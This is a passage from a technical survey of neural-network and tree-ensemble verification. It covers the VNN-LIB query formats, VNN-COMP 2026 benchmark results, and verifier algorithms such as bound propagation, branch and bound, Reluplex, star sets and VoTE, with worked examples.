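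The requirement comes from a method that replaces the controller with simple linear formulas, one for each region of the input space, plus a margin for error. The verifier has to confirm that the margin is wide enough:

$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; Ax + b + U_{lb} \le f(x) \le Ax + b + U_{ub}.$$

Both limits contain $x$, and the proposers could not state such limits in VNN-LIB 1.0. They therefore added a skip connection, which copies the inputs past the other layers to the output, and then a linear layer that combines the copies with the steering command.

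Suppose, with invented numbers, that the formula for one region is $-0.7p - 0.4\theta$ and the margin is 0.1 either way. The extra layer computes

$$z = f(x) + 0.7p + 0.4\theta,$$

which is the difference between the controller and the formula. A counterexample is now any input with $z < -0.1$ or $z > 0.1$, and VNN-LIB 1.0 can say that. But the coefficients 0.7 and 0.4 are part of the network, so a different formula needs a different network file.

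SobolBox was among the nine tools that solved all 60 instances, so its estimates of the output range were good enough on this benchmark. They were less reliable on cGAN, a related benchmark in which a generator produces an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance and a second network uses the image to estimate that distance. The estimate must fall within a range slightly wider than the range of chosen distances. The networks have 500,000 to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The two best tools solved 20 of the 21 instances. SobolBox gave 19 answers that the organisers accepted, but two penalties for incorrect results reduced its score to zero.

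### Safety certificates over a whole state space

Most benchmarks examine a small part of the input space, but Cersyve, proposed by researchers at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University, covers all of a bounded state space. Its networks are safety certificates for control tasks. A certificate $h$ assigns a number to every state of the system, and we can take a value of zero or less to mean "safe".

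The certificate has to meet two conditions. Every state that it calls safe must satisfy the task's constraints, and the controller must never take the system from a safe state to an unsafe one. The second condition is called forward invariance. In a common notation, $c(x) \le 0$ means that state $x$ satisfies the constraints, $\pi(x)$ is the controller's action and $F$ gives the next state:

$$h(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; c(x) \le 0 \;\text{ and }\; h(F(x, \pi(x))) \le 0.$$

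The braking controller from the first section can illustrate this. Suppose that full force slows the car by 5 metres per second every second, so that it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop. We can call a state safe if the obstacle is at least that far away:

$$h(d,v) = v^2/10 - d.$$

A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 10 metres from the obstacle, is just safe. If the controller applies full braking force, the car stays on the edge of the safe set until it stops. If the controller applies half that force for a tenth of a second, the car is 9.01 metres away and needs 9.51 metres to stop. The car has not hit anything yet, but it has left the safe set, so this state is a counterexample to forward invariance.

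VNN-LIB 1.0 describes one pass through one network. It can't express a property in which a controller's action passes through the system dynamics and the result is fed back into the certificate. The proposers therefore built the controller, the dynamics and the constraints into each network file, so the verifier only has to check two inequalities on the outputs.

Nine tools found all six violations in 2026, but only three of them also proved the six properties that hold. These were α,β-CROWN, the contest winner, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois; Vibecheck, written at Stony Brook with an AI coding assistant; and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University. The proposers describe nine tasks, each with a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate, but the contest used only 12 networks. The even split between violated and proven properties might mean that the certificates failed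 before fine-tuning and passed afterwards.

### Stability of a quadrotor

The controller of a quadrotor, an aircraft with four rotors, should bring it back to a target state after a disturbance. Engineers prove this with a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If the controller makes $V$ fall at every step, the aircraft keeps moving towards the target.

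LSNC-ReLU divides this requirement into 80 queries. Each covers a randomly chosen ring of states on which $V$ lies between two values. For a system that moves in steps, the usual condition is

$$c_1 < V(x) < c_2 \;\Rightarrow\; V(F(x, \pi(x))) < V(x).$$

The precondition contains $V(x)$, a trained function. A VNN-LIB 1.0 file can't compute $V(x)$, so the network has to output its value.

The equations of motion for a quadrotor also involve trigonometric functions. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, trained a small ReLU network to approximate the motion and built it into the model, so a verifier needs to handle only ReLUs. A proof therefore applies to the approximated motion, and applying it to a real quadrotor would still require a bound on the difference between the approximation and the true equations.

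α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, with a time limit of under half a minute each. The next best were NNV, from Vanderbilt University, with nine instances and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, with eight. All 17 of these were violations, so neither tool completed a proof. α,β-CROWN had an advantage on this benchmark because its developers had already worked on the problem. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce the team's claim that a new technique cut the total running time on neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. Vibecheck's equal result shows that the queries were also within reach of another team.

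### Limits on a power grid

Grid operators have to decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand without overloading any line. This optimisation problem is called AC optimal power flow, and ml4acopf tests networks that predict its solution from the demand at each point of the grid. The benchmark has four kinds of requirement:

- The power flowing into each junction equals the power flowing out.
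- No line carries more than its thermal limit.
- Every generator stays within its output limits.
- Every voltage stays within its limits.

A predicted solution will rarely satisfy every equation exactly, so the benchmark asks whether the worst violation stays within a tolerance. Let $\ell^0$ be a demand for which a valid solution exists, and $r_k$ the violation of requirement $k$:

$$|\ell_i - \ell^0_i| \le \delta_i \text{ for all } i \;\Rightarrow\; r_k(\ell, f(\ell)) \le \varepsilon_k.$$

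Computing $r_k$ takes some physics. In the textbook model of a simple line between junctions $i$ and $j$, the power that enters at $i$ is

$$P_{ij} = g V_i^2 - V_i V_j\,(g\cos\theta_{ij} + b\sin\theta_{ij}),$$

where $V$ is voltage, $\theta_{ij}$ is the phase difference between the two ends, and $g$ and $b$ describe the line. VNN-LIB has no sine or cosine. The proposers, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, added a second component to each network that evaluates the violations. This moved the difficulty from the specification to the model, because a verifier now has to bound squares, sines and cosines as well as ReLUs.

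α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 instances, Vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40. The proposers had chosen the perturbations and tolerances so that a simple gradient search would not find a counterexample. Three tools nevertheless found six violations. SuperSimple, which relies on gradient search for counterexamples, found none. Anyone who had relied on the gradient search alone would have accepted those six properties.

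### Joining two copies of a network

Full monotonicity compares two arbitrary inputs. For the braking controller, we want a higher speed never to lead to weaker braking at the same distance:

$$v \le v' \;\Rightarrow\; f(d,v) \le f(d,v').$$

We can express this property in VNN-LIB 1.0 by joining two copies of the controller into one network. Its inputs are the distance $d$, the speed $v$ and a speed increase $s \ge 0$. One copy computes $f(d,v)$ and the other computes $f(d,v+s)$, so the violation is an ordinary comparison of two outputs. The network must also output $v+s$ so that the VNN-LIB file can keep it below the highest permitted speed.

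*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to joining networks. The verifier receives one large network with no indication that its halves are identical, so it can't reuse bounds from one copy in the other. It also checks a different file from the one deployed, so a mistake in the joining step could produce a correct proof about the wrong model.

A benchmark can differ from the original system more than this. NN4Sys, a benchmark on neural networks inside computer systems, includes learned indexes, which predict where a database has stored a record. In the original design, one network chooses which of several others will make the prediction. Verifiers could not handle this selection step, so the benchmark uses one larger network trained to do the whole job. Proofs about the larger network do not apply to the original design, which could still contain errors that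 the larger network does not.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025, in time for the 2026 contest. A query now starts with a version number, then declares its networks, then lists the assertions. Each declaration gives a name, a type and a shape for every input and output. The user passes the networks to the verifier separately as ONNX files, the contest's standard network format, and specifies which file belongs to which declared network.

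One query can declare several networks, and each can have several inputs and outputs. For example, an image and a table of data about it can be separate inputs. A query can also name an intermediate result inside a network and constrain it. The keyword `equal-to` marks two declarations that refer to the same file, and `isomorphic-to` marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Both keywords let a verifier transfer bounds from one network to the other.

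Types such as `float32` record which kind of number a query is about, because a proof for real numbers can fail for rounded ones, as in the SoftSign example in the first section. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, even where a conversion would be harmless. But declaring a type doesn't change how a verifier computes, so a tool that reads `float32` and then treats the values as real numbers can still give an unsound answer.

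The formal meaning of a query also depends on the meaning of its ONNX file, which isn't formally defined. Roy and colleagues list what any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function that each model computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. New versions of ONNX won't require a new VNN-LIB, but somebody still has to define the listed items precisely for ONNX. A working group formed in 2024 to define part of ONNX had not announced a release date by 2026.

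Sources disagree about whether the arithmetic in version 2.0 is new. Ladner and colleagues list linear constraints and nonlinear operations among the new features, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 offers the same arithmetic as version 1.0. Version 1.0 had no precise syntax, so the operations it allowed depended partly on the tool. The grammar of version 2.0 explicitly permits addition, subtraction and multiplication, including products of variables.

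This makes some of the workarounds unnecessary. The assertion can now include $Ax + b$ directly, so the taxiing requirement no longer needs a skip connection. If the dynamics need only sums and products, a certificate query could declare the certificate twice and use equations to link the second copy's input to the next state. The power-grid benchmark would still need its second component, because the grammar has no sine or cosine.

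### A monotonicity query in VNN-LIB 2.0

The braking requirement applies to distances from 0 to 20 metres and speeds from 10 to 30 metres per second. In each input, position `[0,0]` holds the distance and `[0,1]` holds the speed.

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network slower
  (declare-input A float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network faster
  (equal-to slower)
  (declare-input C float32 [1,2])
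  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))

; permitted distances and speeds
(assert (and (>= A[0,0] 0.0) (<= A[0,0] 20.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[0,1] 10.0) (<= A[0,1] 30.0)))
(assert (and (>= C[0,0] 0.0) (<= C[0,0] 20.0)))
(assert (and (>= C[0,1] 10.0) (<= C[0,1] 30.0)))

; same distance, at least the same speed
(assert (== A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (<= A[0,1] C[0,1]))

; negated requirement: weaker braking at the higher speed
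(assert (< D[0,0] B[0,0]))
```

As in version 1.0, the assertions describe a counterexample, which now consists of two inputs. Suppose the controller computes $0.9 - 0.01\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-20)$. At 10 metres, it brakes with a force of 0.9 at 20 metres per second but only 0.8 at 30. These two states satisfy every assertion, so the verdict is sat.

The faulty controller from the first section, whose braking force drops to 0.1 at 12.35 metres, passes this check. Its output doesn't depend on speed, so the two forces are equal at any distance and the verdict is unsat. Monotonicity doesn't ensure that the force is high enough, so a specification would need both requirements.

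The last line must use the strict `<`. With `<=`, equal forces would satisfy the assertion, so every pair of states at the same distance would count as a counterexample for that controller. Ladner and colleagues mention that the parser of Agate, a 2026 entrant, did not yet support strict inequalities.

Relational queries also require a verifier to reason about two runs together. The faulty controller's force ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 over the whole region. If a verifier bounds the two runs separately, it can conclude only that their difference lies between −0.8 and 0.8, although the true difference is always zero. To prove the property, it has to account for both runs using the same distance and weights. PyRAT's developers credit bounds that relate the two runs for their tool's ability to handle the new queries.

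### The benchmarks that need version 2.0

All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 contest came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0, so tools could use version 1.0 if they did not recognize something in version 2.0. The extended track holds benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include in the regular track. Four of its benchmarks existed only in version 2.0, each with 50 instances and an average time limit of about 100 seconds. The table gives the verdicts of α,β-CROWN, which solved all 200 instances.

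| Benchmark | Networks | Held | Violated | Share solved by other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 31 | 0 | 50 | Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV 100%; CORA 94% |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | 46 | 4 | PyRAT 80%; Vibecheck 76%; CORA 64% |
| Nonlinear adaptive cruise control | 1 | 34 | 16 | Vibecheck and PyRAT 98%; n2v 78%; NNV 38% |
| smart_turn_multimodal | 1 | 0 | 50 | Vibecheck 100% |

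The organisers had not received descriptions of these benchmarks when they published the results, so their report lists the verdicts but not the requirements. This makes the 50 violations in monotonic ACAS Xu hard to interpret. The networks may have learned the cost table badly, or the table itself may not be monotonic in the sense the benchmark uses.

Every property in monotonic ACAS Xu and smart_turn_multimodal is violated, so a tool that can only find counterexamples could get full marks on both benchmarks. Isomorphic ACAS Xu is a better test of relational proofs, because 46 of its properties hold and the tools' results differed widely. PyRAT proved 40 of the 46 but found none of the four violations, while Vibecheck proved 34 and found all four violations.

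On the 50 cruise control instances, α,β-CROWN reported that 34 properties hold, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance must have received contradictory verdicts, yet no tool was penalized. This may be because the contest gives full points for a counterexample that violates the property only within a small numerical tolerance, but doesn't count it as evidence against a tool that reported a proof.

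## How neural network verifiers decide a query

A property of a ReLU network is easy to check once we know which units are active, but there are usually too many combinations of active and inactive units to check each one. Verifiers therefore compute bounds on the network's outputs that hold for many combinations at once, and they consider cases separately only where those bounds are too loose to decide the property.

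We can follow the main methods on a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

The property to verify is that the output is at most 1.5. Only one of the two units can be active at a time, so the output is the difference between the inputs, which never exceeds 1. The property therefore holds, but a verifier still has to prove it.

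### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron, one layer at a time. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ each lie between −1 and 1. Applying a ReLU to each narrows the range to 0 to 1. The output is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so it lies between 0 and 2.

An upper limit of 2 neither proves nor disproves the property, which allows at most 1.5. The output could reach 2 only if both units returned 1 at once, but the first returns 1 only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the second only when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. Intervals miss this conflict because they record the range of each value but not how it depends on the inputs.

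### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps that connection. Each unit gets two linear functions, one that never exceeds its output and one that never falls below it. If the number $z$ entering a ReLU lies between a negative limit $l$ and a positive limit $u$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper function is the straight line between the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le (z+1)/2$ and

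$$f(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The inputs cancel, and the verifier has proved the property without separating any cases.

Larger networks are rarely this easy to verify. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign within the region is called stable, and its output needs no approximation. Approximating each unstable ReLU adds some error, and the errors build up from layer to layer. The Relusplitter benchmark makes existing ACAS Xu queries harder by rewriting the network so that stable ReLUs become unstable.

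The slope $\alpha$ of the lower function can be any number from 0 to 1, and a good choice gives tighter limits. According to Ladner and colleagues, the contest winner α,β-CROWN optimises its bounds by gradient ascent. The milder version of the braking controller from the first section shows how much this can help:

$$f(d,v) = 0.9 - 4\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(d-12.33) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d-12.35) + \mathrm{ReLU}(d-12.37)].$$

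Interval bounds give a lower limit of −60.3 for this controller, whose true minimum is 0.82. Linear bounds with the best slope for the middle ReLU raise that limit to −36.9, which is still too low to prove the property.

### Branch and bound

When the limits are too loose, a verifier can divide the query into smaller ones. Branch and bound repeats three steps:

1. Calculate limits on the output over the current region. If they rule out a violation, this region is finished.
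2. If they don't, look for a counterexample in the region. If one turns up, the answer is sat and the search ends.
3. If neither step settles the matter, split the region and apply the same steps to each part.

The verifier returns unsat once it has finished every part. Most modern network verifiers combine splitting and bound propagation in this way, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026).

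*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying networks that control other systems, distinguishes two ways to split a region. An input split cuts the range of one input, usually in half. A neuron split divides the region according to whether a chosen ReLU is active.

In the half of the neuron split where $x_1 \ge x_2$, the first unit returns $x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1, and the second returns 0, so the output is at most 1. The other half is the same with the inputs exchanged, so neither half needs further splitting and the property holds.

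This argument uses the condition $x_1 \ge x_2$ to switch off the *second* unit, which a verifier can easily miss. If it only marks the first unit as active and recalculates intervals from the original input ranges, the second unit can still return 1 and the limit stays at 2. β-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles splits, gives each split condition a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. In the half where $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$,

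$$x_2 - x_1 \;\le\; x_2 - x_1 + \beta\,(x_1 - x_2),$$

because the added term cannot be negative. With $\beta = 1$ the right-hand side is zero, so the second unit is inactive throughout this half.

Splitting the input also works here, even with plain intervals. Splitting the range of $x_1$ at 0.5 lowers the limit to 1.5 in each half, which is just enough. Splitting the range of $x_2$ as well lowers it to 1 in all four quarters.

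The quality of the bounds matters much more on the braking controller. With linear bounds, splitting once on the middle ReLU, at a distance of 12.35 metres, gives a lower limit of 0.82 on both sides and completes the proof. With interval bounds and a distance range that is repeatedly halved, the proof takes about 200 pieces. Nearly all lie beyond 12.37 metres, where the three ReLUs are all active and cancel exactly. Interval bounds treat the three as unrelated, so they need very short pieces even though the braking force is constant there.

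### Five inputs or thousands

Halving the range of every input once produces $2^n$ boxes for $n$ inputs. For ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, halving every range once produces 32 boxes and halving every range three times produces 32,768. That is still manageable, since each box needs only a quick calculation and a graphics processor can handle many boxes together. For a colour image with 3,072 inputs, halving every range once would produce about $10^{925}$ boxes.

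A verifier doesn't have to cut every input's range, but a few cuts achieve very little for an image. If all 3,072 inputs contribute equally to the width of an output range, halving one input's range reduces that width by about one part in 6,000. With five inputs, the same cut reduces it by a tenth. The gain can be greater in practice because smaller boxes also make some ReLUs stable.

Input splitting suits queries in which few inputs can vary, even if the network has many. For example, it suits some properties in a benchmark built on VGGNet16, an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs, because they let only a single pixel change. It also suits the taxiing controller from the previous section, which has four inputs because a generator produces the image.

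Neuron splits don't depend on the number of inputs in this way. Each one removes the approximation error of one ReLU, however many pixels feed into it. Splitting can stop once every unstable unit has been split, because each case is then a linear program. Input splitting has no such last step, and if the output exactly reaches its permitted limit, the boxes may have to keep shrinking forever. But the number of neuron splits can also grow exponentially, and deep networks have many units to choose from.

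PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, while CORA splits both at the same time. α,β-CROWN supports both kinds of splitting. For smaller networks, it can also give the problem to a mixed integer solver, which represents the state of each unstable ReLU with a variable that must be 0 or 1.

The order of the splits also affects the running time, because a good early split can make many other ReLUs stable, while a poor one doubles the work for little gain. Verifiers usually choose splits by hand-written rules. *Learning to Split* (2025) instead trains a splitting rule by reinforcement learning on about 5% of the queries in each test set and evaluates it on the rest. One test set is the 180 queries from ACAS Xu properties 1 to 4.

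### Reluplex: repairing a candidate counterexample

Reluplex starts with a candidate counterexample rather than with limits on the output. The candidate breaks some of the constraints, and Reluplex fixes the violations one at a time. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex works with variables that have limits and are linked by linear equations. Some variables are free to change, and the equations determine the others. When a determined variable is outside its limits, simplex swaps it with a free one, a step called a pivot, and then sets it to a permitted value.

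A ReLU is not a linear equation. Katz and colleagues therefore give each unit one variable for its input and another for its output, and allow the two to disagree temporarily. In the small network, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the inputs of the two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$ their outputs, and $y$ the sum. Suppose we ask whether $y$ can be at least 0.5. All variables start at zero:

1. The output $y$ is too small, so the search raises it to 0.5. Since $y = h_1 + h_2$, it also raises $h_1$ to 0.5.
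2. The first unit is now inconsistent, with an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. The search raises $z_1$ to 0.5. Since $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$, it also raises $x_1$ to 0.5.
3. The equation $z_2 = x_2 - x_1$ now gives −0.5. Its ReLU is 0, which matches $h_2$, so every constraint holds.

The answer is sat, with $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0$. The search never had to decide in advance which units were active. (Katz and colleagues work through nearly the same example with a single input.)

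To prove a property, Reluplex has to show that no repair can succeed, which it does by tightening the limits on its variables. A counterexample to our property needs an output above 1.5. Since each unit returns at most 1, both must return more than 0.5. Both units are therefore active and their inputs equal their outputs, so $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ both exceed 0.5. This is impossible because they add up to zero, so the property is proved, again without a split.

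Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times, a number that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed the state of all the others. Reluplex can also undo several splits at once when it finds a contradiction. For example, if the eighth nested split exposes a conflict that the fifth one caused, Reluplex can discard the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

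General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues tried eight simple, satisfiable queries on two ACAS Xu networks and gave each solver four hours. Among solvers for logical formulas with arithmetic, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each but timed out whenever it had to split a query into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one query.

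The size of the region strongly affected Reluplex's running time. Katz and colleagues checked local robustness around five inputs of one ACAS Xu network. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and about four hours at 0.1.

### Star sets: following every path

A verifier can also calculate exactly which outputs the network can produce. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, run the network on a whole set of inputs at once. They represent it as a star set:

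$$\{\,c + G a \;:\; a \in P\,\}.$$

Here $P$ is a region with flat sides, described by linear inequalities, and the vector $c$ and matrix $G$ map it to the current layer. A layer's weights and biases change only $c$ and $G$. At each ReLU, the verifier uses linear programming to check whether the unit's input can be positive, negative or both. A positive input passes through unchanged, and a negative one becomes zero. If both are possible, the verifier splits the set in two and adds an inequality to each copy of $P$.

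In the small network, $P$ starts as the square of all permitted inputs. The first unit's input can be positive or negative, so the verifier cuts the square along its diagonal into two triangles. On each triangle, the second unit's input has only one sign, so no further split is needed. The verifier therefore follows two paths through the network, although two units could give up to four. On both paths, the output ranges from 0 to 1, so it never reaches the forbidden region above 1.5.

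Because the method makes no approximation, it can also return more than one counterexample. The inequalities in $P$ describe exactly which inputs take each path, and the verifier can narrow these to the counterexamples by adding the condition that the output violates the property. NNV, the tool where this method first appeared, can construct the complete set of counterexamples this way.

The weakness is the number of paths. To reduce the computation for each path, Bak and colleagues added a zonotope, a simpler set obtained by applying a linear map to a box. A zonotope cannot store the extra inequalities from splits, so it is somewhat too large. But its limits can be calculated with a simple sum, and if they show that a unit's input has one sign, the verifier can skip the linear program.

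Search order also mattered. The original method worked through the network roughly layer by layer and solved about 90 of 180 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of ten minutes each. Following one path to its end before starting the next raised this to about 120, mainly because it reached violations sooner. Adding the zonotopes and a stored sample point, which both reduced the number of linear programs to solve, raised it to about 145.

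### ACAS Xu in 2017: ten days of computing

Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on their 171 queries. The times below cover the queries that finished.

| Property | Holds | Violated | Timed out | Total time (hours) | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 | 372,903 |
| 3 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 58,914 |
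| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Reluplex proved 130 queries, found 36 violations and timed out on five, taking about 244 hours in total. It needed roughly three million splits, far fewer than $2^{300}$. For every property, the maximum depth of nested splits averaged 69 or less, so the search did not split on most of the 300 ReLUs.

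Property 1 took almost half of the total time, at about 2.7 hours per proof compared with five minutes for property 4. Yet judging by the next set of results, property 1 is probably the easiest of the ten to prove by bound propagation.

### ACAS Xu in 2020: all 180 instances in under ten minutes each

The improved path enumeration, running 12 threads on a laptop, decided all 180 instances of properties 1 to 4 in under ten minutes each. According to Bak and colleagues, no earlier method had done this. Their code became part of the verifier nnenum.

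Bak and colleagues compared their path enumeration method with Marabou (the successor to Reluplex), NNV, and Neurify, which combines bounds with input splits. All the tools agreed on the verdicts. Neurify was clearly the fastest on property 1. Bak and colleagues explain that the forbidden outputs are so far from what the networks produce that very rough bounds are enough to rule them out, while path enumeration still follows every path. They contrast the limit of 1500 with the output of $N_{1,1}$, which stays below 1. That probably exaggerates the gap, since the limit becomes about 3.99 when scaled the same way as the network's outputs.

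On properties 2 to 4, path enumeration beat Neurify whenever a query took more than about two seconds. A version of NNV that used one approximate star set for the whole region, without splitting, verified only 68 of the 180 instances, and exact enumeration was also quick on those.

Path enumeration also completed the six properties that each concern a single network. On property 9, it followed 338,600 paths about 150 times faster than NNV did. On property 7, where Reluplex had timed out, it found a violation after hundreds of millions of paths. Property 7 covers the entire input space, so very few ReLUs are stable at the start.

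Bak and colleagues do not recommend the method for large image networks, where the number of paths soon becomes unmanageable. They expected approximate bounds with gradual refinement to work better there. The results of the 2026 contest are consistent with this, since the best tools combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound and used graphics processors.

### ACAS Xu in 2026: 116 seconds per instance

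Ladner and colleagues report results for all 186 instances. The percentages count every verdict that the organisers accepted.

| Tool | Reported as holding | Violations found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 98.9% |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 98.4% |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 98.4% |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 96.2% |
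| ACT | 132 | 46 | 95.7% |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 95.2% |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 84.4% |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 63.4% |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 49.5% |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 45.7% |

α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved everything. Agate's zero is misleading because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it reported. SobolBox's 115 "holds" verdicts are not proofs, as the first section explained, although none turned out to be wrong here.

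SuperSimple is useful for comparison because it never splits. It found 38 of the 47 violations by following gradients but proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold, about 39%. For the other 85, its linear bounds were too loose. The stronger tools proved nearly all of these using splitting or exact sets. On this benchmark, most violations are easy to find, and the tools differ mainly in how many properties they can prove.

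Running times have fallen greatly since 2017. PyRAT, for example, took one to three seconds on each of the first 45 instances in the published results. The fall is only partly due to better algorithms. Reluplex was a proof of concept, the 2020 experiments used a laptop, and most of the 2026 entrants used a graphics processor. The queries had also been public for nine years, so developers had time to tune their tools to them.

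Researchers can no longer use a benchmark to rank three tools that all solve it completely. They can still use it to check a new verifier's verdicts against well-established ones and to find out whether a simple method is sufficient.

### Which properties the networks break

We can mostly reconstruct the 47 violations from the earlier results:

| Property | Reported violations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 35 from Reluplex, plus 5 that MathWorks found on the added networks |
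| 3 | 3, all on the added networks |
| 4 | 3, all on the added networks |
| 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 |

These add up to 48, one too many, so at least one report is wrong. The error is most likely in Reluplex's count for property 2, since Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and Katz and colleagues did not claim that their implementation was sound. In that case, 39 of the 45 networks violate property 2. If the error is elsewhere, the number could be 40. Either way, no violations remain for property 1, which apparently holds on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex timed out.

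A violation of property 2 can lead to an unnecessary turn away from a distant intruder, but it is not a missed warning. Properties 3 and 4 require a warning, and both hold on all 42 networks in their original scope. The networks therefore meet the requirements whose violation would be most dangerous, though only within the small regions these two properties cover.

The violation of property 8 is more clearly a fault, because the network's output there differs from its cost table. Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

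The verdict is the same whether a single input or most of the region violates the property. SobolBox found 42 of the 47 violations by sampling and optimisation, which suggests that most of them are not confined to tiny parts of the region. Measuring their extent would require calculating the full set of violating inputs, as exact star sets allow, but the contest requires only one such input.

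## How tree ensemble verifiers decide a query

A tree ensemble's output is constant within boxes of the input space, so it has no slope for linear bounds or gradient searches to use. Verifiers instead have to find combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap.

Two small trees with one input are enough to show the problem:

$$A(x) = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } x \le 3 \\ 1 & \text{if } x > 3 \end{cases} \qquad\quad B(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \le 5 \\ 5 & \text{if } x > 5 \end{cases}$$

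The property is that $A(x) + B(x)$ is at most 8. Adding the largest leaf of each tree gives an upper bound of 10, which is too loose to prove the property. No input reaches 10, because $x$ would have to be both at most 3 and greater than 5. The other three pairs of leaves are possible and give sums of 6, 2 and 6, so the property holds.

### Why verifiers can't list every combination

A tree of depth $d$ has up to $2^d$ leaves, so $K$ such trees have up to $2^{dK}$ combinations of leaves. For 25 trees of depth 10, that is about $1.8 \times 10^{75}$. Many combinations are impossible, such as the pair that sums to 10, and a verifier can discard them. How many it can discard depends on how often the trees test the same inputs.

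The first version of VoTE listed every possible combination and checked each one. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) tried it on models that predict whether two moving vehicles will collide. These models have only six inputs, so their trees often test the same inputs. For a random forest with 25 trees of depth 20, checking robustness on 3,000 test samples took 42 minutes.

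Handwritten digits were much harder. Each image has 784 pixels and the trees mostly test different ones, so their leaves rarely rule each other out. VoTE could list every combination of leaves for four trees of depth 10. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the run with five trees after 72 hours, before it had finished.

### VoTE: bound, check, split

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, changed VoTE so that it computes bounds first and looks at individual leaves only where the bounds are too loose. In simplified form, the algorithm is:

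```
1  verify(trees, region):
2      range = limits on the ensemble's output over region
3      answer = check(region, range)
4      if answer is "pass": return true
5      if answer is "fail": return false
6      choose a tree T from trees
7      for each leaf of T whose box overlaps region:
8          if verify(trees without T, overlap) is false: return false
9      return true
```

**Line 2** sums the smallest leaf value that the region can reach in each tree, and separately sums the largest. A tree that VoTE has already split on contributes the value of a single leaf to both sums.

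**Line 3** passes this range to the property checker, a separate component that contains the requirement. The checker returns "pass" if every output in the range meets the requirement, "fail" if none does, and "unsure" otherwise. Users can replace the checker without changing the rest of VoTE, which allows the tool to handle the ACAS Xu properties as well.

Lines 4 and 5 stop processing a region as soon as the checker returns a conclusive result. If the result is "fail", every input in the region is a counterexample.

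If the result is "unsure", VoTE picks a tree, splits the region along the boxes of that tree's leaves and repeats the procedure on each piece (lines 6 to 8). It then returns true only if every piece has passed (line 9).

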